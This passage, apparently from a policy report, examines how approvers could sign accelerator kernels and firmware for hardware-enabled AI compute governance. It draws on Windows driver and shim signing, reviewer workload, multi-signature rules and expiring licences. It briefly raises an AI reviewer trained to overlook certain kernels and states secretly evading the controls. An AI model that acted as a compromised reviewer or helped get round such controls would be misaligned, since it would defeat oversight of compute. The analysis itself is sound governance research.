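Deleting all logs would protect the developer, but it would leave the verifier with nothing to re-examine if somebody later found a flaw in the gate. The gate could encrypt its logs, store them on the owner's premises and split the key between the owner and the verifier, so that neither could open them alone. An agreement would have to define when the owner must hand over its half, and a cloud provider would have to tell its customers about that possibility before they signed a contract.

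## Who would approve kernels and firmware, and how?

A gate admits whatever its approver signs, so its value depends on how the approver decides. There is no known approval programme for accelerator kernels, but similar programmes for ordinary computers have run for years. Microsoft certifies drivers, which run inside Windows with almost unlimited privileges, and keeps a blocklist of drivers that later prove dangerous. It also signs shim, a small program that lets Linux start on PCs with Secure Boot, after volunteers review it. Apple reviews apps before offering them in its App Store.

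### One kernel, from submission to withdrawal

Suppose an AI company has written a faster attention kernel and wants to run it on gated accelerators. An approval programme could handle it in nine steps:

1. The company proves its identity. Shim's reviewers send each named contact an encrypted message, often a list of random words to copy into the public review, as shim-review's *Reviewer guidelines* explain.
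2. The company submits the source code, the machine code, the compiler version and settings, and the limits on the kernel's arguments. If it submits only machine code, the approver has to rely more heavily on automated analysis.
3. The approver compiles the source and compares hashes. Shim's reviewers require the submitter to fix any build that they can't reproduce.
4. Software checks which memory the kernel can reach, compares the code with earlier versions and applies the approver's rules.
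5. A person examines whatever the software could not settle. shim-review warns that custom changes to shim take more time and need a full explanation.
6. The approver signs a record containing the kernel's hash, its argument limits, the chips it may run on and an expiry date.
7. The approver adds the record to a public log like the one proposed for firmware, and gates refuse kernels that are missing from it.
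8. The company sends the kernel, the signed record and proof of the log entry to its gates.
9. The approval expires unless the approver renews it. If someone finds a flaw earlier, the approver adds the hash to a list of withdrawn kernels.

Firmware could go through the same approval process. There is much less of it, and each image can affect everything the chip does, so people could examine every release.

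### What went wrong with signed drivers and boot loaders

Microsoft's identity checks have not kept criminals out. Group-IB, a security company, linked more than 620 drivers, 80 certificates and 60 accounts in Microsoft's certification programme to malicious campaigns since 2020. Applicants prove who they are mainly through documents and a phone call. One company with no visible business was signing malicious drivers within two months of its creation. Group-IB suggests checking applicants in person, which would be easier for accelerator kernels because fewer organisations write them. But a governance programme also has to deal with well-known companies breaking the rules. Identity checks make it easier to hold those companies responsible, but do not make their kernels safe.

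Under an older Microsoft programme, driver publishers held their own signing keys. This led to abuse and stolen credentials, according to *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026). Microsoft ended the programme in 2021 and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows still trusted them in some cases until a change that began in April 2026.

Signatures often remain valid after the certificate behind them expires. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) explains that a signed Windows program with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the publisher's certificate expires. Secure Boot behaves similarly. Steve (2026) lists 27 June 2026 as the expiry date of the Microsoft certificate behind shim's signatures, and Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* says existing systems will still start. This is convenient for PC owners, but a gate needs an expiry date after which it refuses the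 kernel itself.

Microsoft has also certified harmful drivers. It scans every submission for malware and requires compatibility tests, yet it has confirmed that criminals used certified drivers in attacks. In one case, according to SC Media, security companies reported the problem on 19 October 2022 and Microsoft revoked the certificates 55 days later, on 13 December. In the next case, OnMSFT's *Microsoft addresses malicious exploitation of certified Windows drivers* (2023) reports that Sophos notified Microsoft in early February and that the company issued its advisory about five months later, on 11 July. By then, researchers had identified 133 unsafe drivers, not all of them certified.

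Revocations then have to reach users' machines. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* reports that many computers received no new blocklist for almost three years. Microsoft's *The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* (2022) describes a fix for one cause, which was that only full releases of Windows updated the list. Microsoft still typically updates it only once or twice a year, with optional updates in between, and holds back some blocks to avoid breaking working systems. For example, Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) warns that blocking one driver could make some backup programs fail. That driver's flaw has a catalogue number from 2023, so the block came more than two years later.

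Microsoft recommends allowlists over blocklists where possible, and a gate would use an allowlist. But that does not make it any easier to withdraw a kernel that thousands of machines depend on.

Slow reviews cause a different kind of harm. In *Please resolve the seemingly stalled secure boot shim issue*, maxamillion complained that a stalled review was keeping people from installing CentOS Stream 10, a version of Linux, with Secure Boot on. A 2026 slide titled *shim-review* describes the reviewers as volunteers from several Linux projects. Nagy (2026) covered the difficulties for submitters and reviewers in *Secure Boot*, an October conference talk. Apple, which pays its reviewers, says it handles 90% of submissions within 24 hours.

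Linux projects avoid most of the approval delay by signing some components themselves. In a comment on *A report from the 2022 Image-Based Linux Summit*, mjg59 (2022) explained that shim lets each project sign its own fast-changing components, because nobody wants to wait a month to release an update. An approver could likewise let a technical body sign routine kernels under agreed rules.

Windows also shows one way to introduce a new rule. Waxman describes an evaluation period of at least 100 hours and two or three reboots, during which Windows records the drivers it would block but lets them run. If it finds any, the period starts again. A gate could use a similar trial, but it would need a fixed end date. If the trial started again whenever the gate found an unapproved kernel, an owner could postpone enforcement forever by continuing to run one.

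### How many reviewers would it take?

Nobody has published the number of new kernels the AI industry writes each day, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If a careful human review takes 30 minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, one reviewer can handle 12 kernels a day.

The first row of the table assumes 50 operators that each replace a full set of 76 kernels once a month. Llama-3.2-3B used 76 kernels, counting by name, in the test described earlier. The second row assumes 2,000 kernel developers who each try 20 new versions a day. The third adds automatic tuning with 200 settings per version.

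| Case | Kernels per working day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators running finished models | About 180 | 15 |
| Developers testing new versions | 40,000 | About 3,300 |
| The same versions with automatic tuning | 8 million | About 670,000 |

Human review is practical for finished services, but not once the average developer produces more than 12 versions a day, because each developer then needs more than one full-time reviewer. AI models that write kernels could easily exceed that rate. Shorter reviews wouldn't help enough. Apple said in 2024 that about 500 people reviewed some 132,500 app submissions a week, which allows roughly nine minutes for each. At that speed the second case would still need 1,000 reviewers, and nine minutes is very little time to understand machine code.

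Computers could manage the volume. At the 30 milliseconds that Honeycomb needed for its slowest kernel, 8 million kernels a day would take 67 hours of processor time, so three processor cores could keep up. Compiling each kernel again to check the hash, at ten seconds per kernel, would occupy about 930 cores all day, which is a small number for an industry that runs millions of accelerators.

The number of unclear cases matters more than the computing cost. If the software referred 1% of the 8 million tuned kernels to a person, the programme would need about 6,700 reviewers. The software therefore has to recognise when 200 tuned versions come from one source file and treat them as a single case, which would leave 40,000 cases. Referring 1% of those would take 33 reviewers. Another 33 could re-examine a random 1% of the kernels that had passed, to look for mistakes in the software. An attested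 compiler could go further and sign tuned versions automatically.

If the log listed every tuned version, it would gain two billion entries over 250 working days. A proof that one entry was present would still need only 31 hashes of 48 bytes each, or about 1.5 KB.

### Requiring several signatures

A single approver could approve anything or refuse everything. For updates to the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne propose a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which a device accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* listed parties have signed it. The same rule could protect a gate's allowlist.

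Suppose five parties, A to E, hold keys and the gate requires three signatures. An update arrives with two signatures from A, one from B and one from F:

1. The gate computes the update's hash.
2. It ignores F, whose key is not on the list.
3. It checks A's signature and B's, and counts A only once.
4. That makes two valid signers, so it refuses the update.
5. D adds a valid signature. The gate now counts three and accepts.

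Raising *k* makes a false approval harder but a deadlock more likely. The last column below assumes that each party has an independent 2% chance of losing its key in a given year.

| Signatures required from five parties | Stolen keys needed to forge an approval | Parties needed to block one | Yearly chance that lost keys block every approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4% |
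| 5 | 5 | 1 | 9.6% |

The independence assumption is generous. If all five kept their keys in the same model of secure hardware, one flaw could expose them all.

Petrie and Aarne would vary the number of signatures required with the type of update. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while an adjustment within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. For kernels, all five parties could agree on the rules and then sign a one-month certificate for the technical body that applies them. That body could approve an urgent kernel the same day. If it misused its key, the parties could decline to renew the certificate.

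Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the main signers to be powerful states or groups of states. Smaller states might share one key as a bloc, and large companies might negotiate votes of their own. Parties could also hold different numbers of votes. In that case, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a decision alone. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

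### Licences that force updates

The flexHEG design makes permission expire by default because ordering the chip to stop would not work reliably. As Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the order. Similarly, signing a new allowlist has no effect if the owner keeps the old one.

Petrie and Aarne would give each device a licence with a time limit and a minimum version number. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the licence has expired or if its own software is older than the minimum. A gate could apply the same test to its allowlist and its list of withdrawn kernels. Suppose a gate holds list 41, and the approver issues list 42 to withdraw a kernel. The next licence requires list 42 or later, so the owner must update the list to keep using the accelerator. Licences can arrive by any channel, including a portable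 drive, so the machine doesn't need an internet connection.

The device needs a trustworthy clock for this. It could count processor cycles instead, but an owner might then leave the chip idle to save up permitted use.

Shorter licences spread changes faster but make failures at the approver more disruptive. An owner could run a withdrawn kernel for up to three months under a three-month licence, but for at most a week under a seven-day one. If operators renew seven-day licences halfway through, at evenly spread times, their chips will have between 3.5 and 7 days left at any moment. A five-day failure of the approver's service would then stop about 43% of the chips. The same failure would stop no chips with three-month licences renewed halfway through.

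Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with short licence periods, such as one month, while the software is new and likely to need fixes. The periods could lengthen later, or shorten again if AI development speeds up. Petrie recommends licences that last days or longer, with satellite links or physical delivery as backups. Frequent renewal is harder for isolated machines, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction, so that licences could enter without letting secrets out.

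### Cases that need special treatment

#### Urgent repairs

A company that finds a security flaw in its own kernel may be unable to wait for a full review of the fix. The approver could examine only the differences between the repaired version and the approved one, then sign the repaired version with a signature valid for a week. If the full review then found a problem, the provisional approval would lapse. This works best for small changes, and a large rewrite should go through the ordinary process even if it is labelled an emergency.

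#### A flaw in a kernel that everyone uses

Withdrawing a popular matrix-multiplication kernel because of a flaw could stop most of the world's gated accelerators at once. If the flaw appears only with certain arguments, the approver can tighten the argument limits instead. For example, if the kernel writes outside its memory only for sequences longer than 8,192 tokens, limiting sequences to that length would protect everyone and leave shorter requests unaffected.

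Where no such limit exists, the approver could publish a replacement, give operators a few days to test it and then withdraw the original. During those days the flawed kernel stays in use, and potential attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. The approver has to weigh that risk against the damage from an immediate stop. Agreeing beforehand on a maximum delay for each level of severity would help, because the Windows cases suggest that delays otherwise stretch to months.

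#### Secret kernels

A developer may not want a competitor or a foreign state to read its fastest kernel. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector read sensitive records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. That protects a long dataset better than a kernel, whose most valuable idea may be short enough to remember.

An AI reviewer could leak less if it reported only its conclusion, a possibility Petrie and colleagues raise. Scher and Thiergart describe isolated environments that run only code both sides have approved, without giving either side access to the other's secrets. The reviewer could read the kernel in such an environment and report only whether it passes. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The two sides would also have to agree that the AI reviewer was competent and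 that nobody had trained it to overlook certain kernels.

Microsoft handles confidential drivers more simply. Waxman explains that it now lets an organisation approve its own drivers on machines whose Secure Boot keys the organisation controls. In governance, this approach would let the regulated company approve its own code, so it could apply only where the machines were too limited to break the rule.

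#### Research

Researchers could test kernels that they will soon discard on a small cluster with slow connections, like the one suggested earlier. Aarne and Petrie would allow any computation there and give the cluster about as much computing power as malicious actors could obtain anyway, for instance from consumer chips. The gates would have to verify the connections, since otherwise a company could join many exempt clusters into a large one.

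An exemption would also cut the review load. If the 2,000 developers in the estimate tested freely on exempt clusters and each submitted one finished kernel a week, the programme would receive 400 kernels per working day, which about 33 people could review. The exemption wouldn't help with kernels that fail only at large scale, so the approver would still need a quick way to sign test versions for big clusters.

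#### Lost, stolen or coerced keys

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of signing keys in several countries, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, which is one reason to require several signatures. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would work on only one batch.

If one of the five parties lost its key, the other four could replace it under a three-of-five rule, because an update can change the list of signers. They could not do so if all five signatures were required. A programme that requires unanimity for new rules should therefore require fewer signatures to replace a key.

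A government could force an official to sign, but if the other parties refused, that signature would be useless unless the government coerced enough of them too. Secret signatures are harder to rule out. Petrie and Aarne note that to prove it had not signed something, a party would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting approvals. They leave the details to future research.

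### Who could halt computing?

If licences expire, an approver can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. In the configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe as simple and probably workable, every major approver must sign each update, and each update expires after about three months. Without a further safeguard, one state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update.

PC owners already depend on a few companies in a milder way. LWN observes that Microsoft and the hardware makers control Secure Boot's root keys, so Linux developers will always struggle somewhat to keep up. But many PC owners can turn Secure Boot off, an option the owner of a gated accelerator would not have.

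Aarne and Petrie, Petrie and Aarne, and Petrie and colleagues discuss several safeguards. Each one weakens the system in some other respect.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would limit | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign new rules | Rules aimed at one member | The member most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can be |
| *k* of *n* approvers must sign | One member blocking a necessary rule | A large enough group can impose rules on the others |
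| Some approvers can extend the current version | One member stopping all chips by refusing to sign | Some members might secretly keep older, weaker rules |
| A licence from any one of several states is enough | One state switching off another's chips | One state can keep a violator's chips running |
| An irrevocable baseline | A complete shutdown | Nobody can force users to repair the baseline |
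| Rules can only become looser | New and abusive restrictions | Approvers cannot respond to a newly discovered danger |

Extending the rules should require a carefully chosen number of signatures. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would reveal which version a chip was running, but the state could claim that some of its chips were missing and could not report. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to withhold it unless the third meets their demands.

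An irrevocable baseline would guarantee that a chip could still work in a small cluster, or run the permanently approved workloads described earlier, after its licence expired. A refusal to sign would then interrupt the development of new models but could leave hospitals and businesses with working services. The level is hard to choose because a generous baseline leaves little for the rules to control, while a very restrictive one gives users little protection. Aarne and Petrie also think a baseline would be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG.

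A general list is harder to abuse than permission granted chip by chip, because it applies to everyone. Kernel approval falls in between, since an approver could refuse a kernel that only one company uses. Publishing the reasons for each refusal, setting a deadline for decisions and allowing appeals to a different body would make this discrimination easier to detect and correct.

None of these safeguards fully addresses the danger that Aarne and Petrie consider most worrying, which is that a state might secretly free its own chips from the rules and then use its veto to keep everyone else's chips bound. The possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major powers. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because states that detected a violation could abandon the limits immediately. Under binding rules, they would first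 need the violator's signature or a way to break their own gates.
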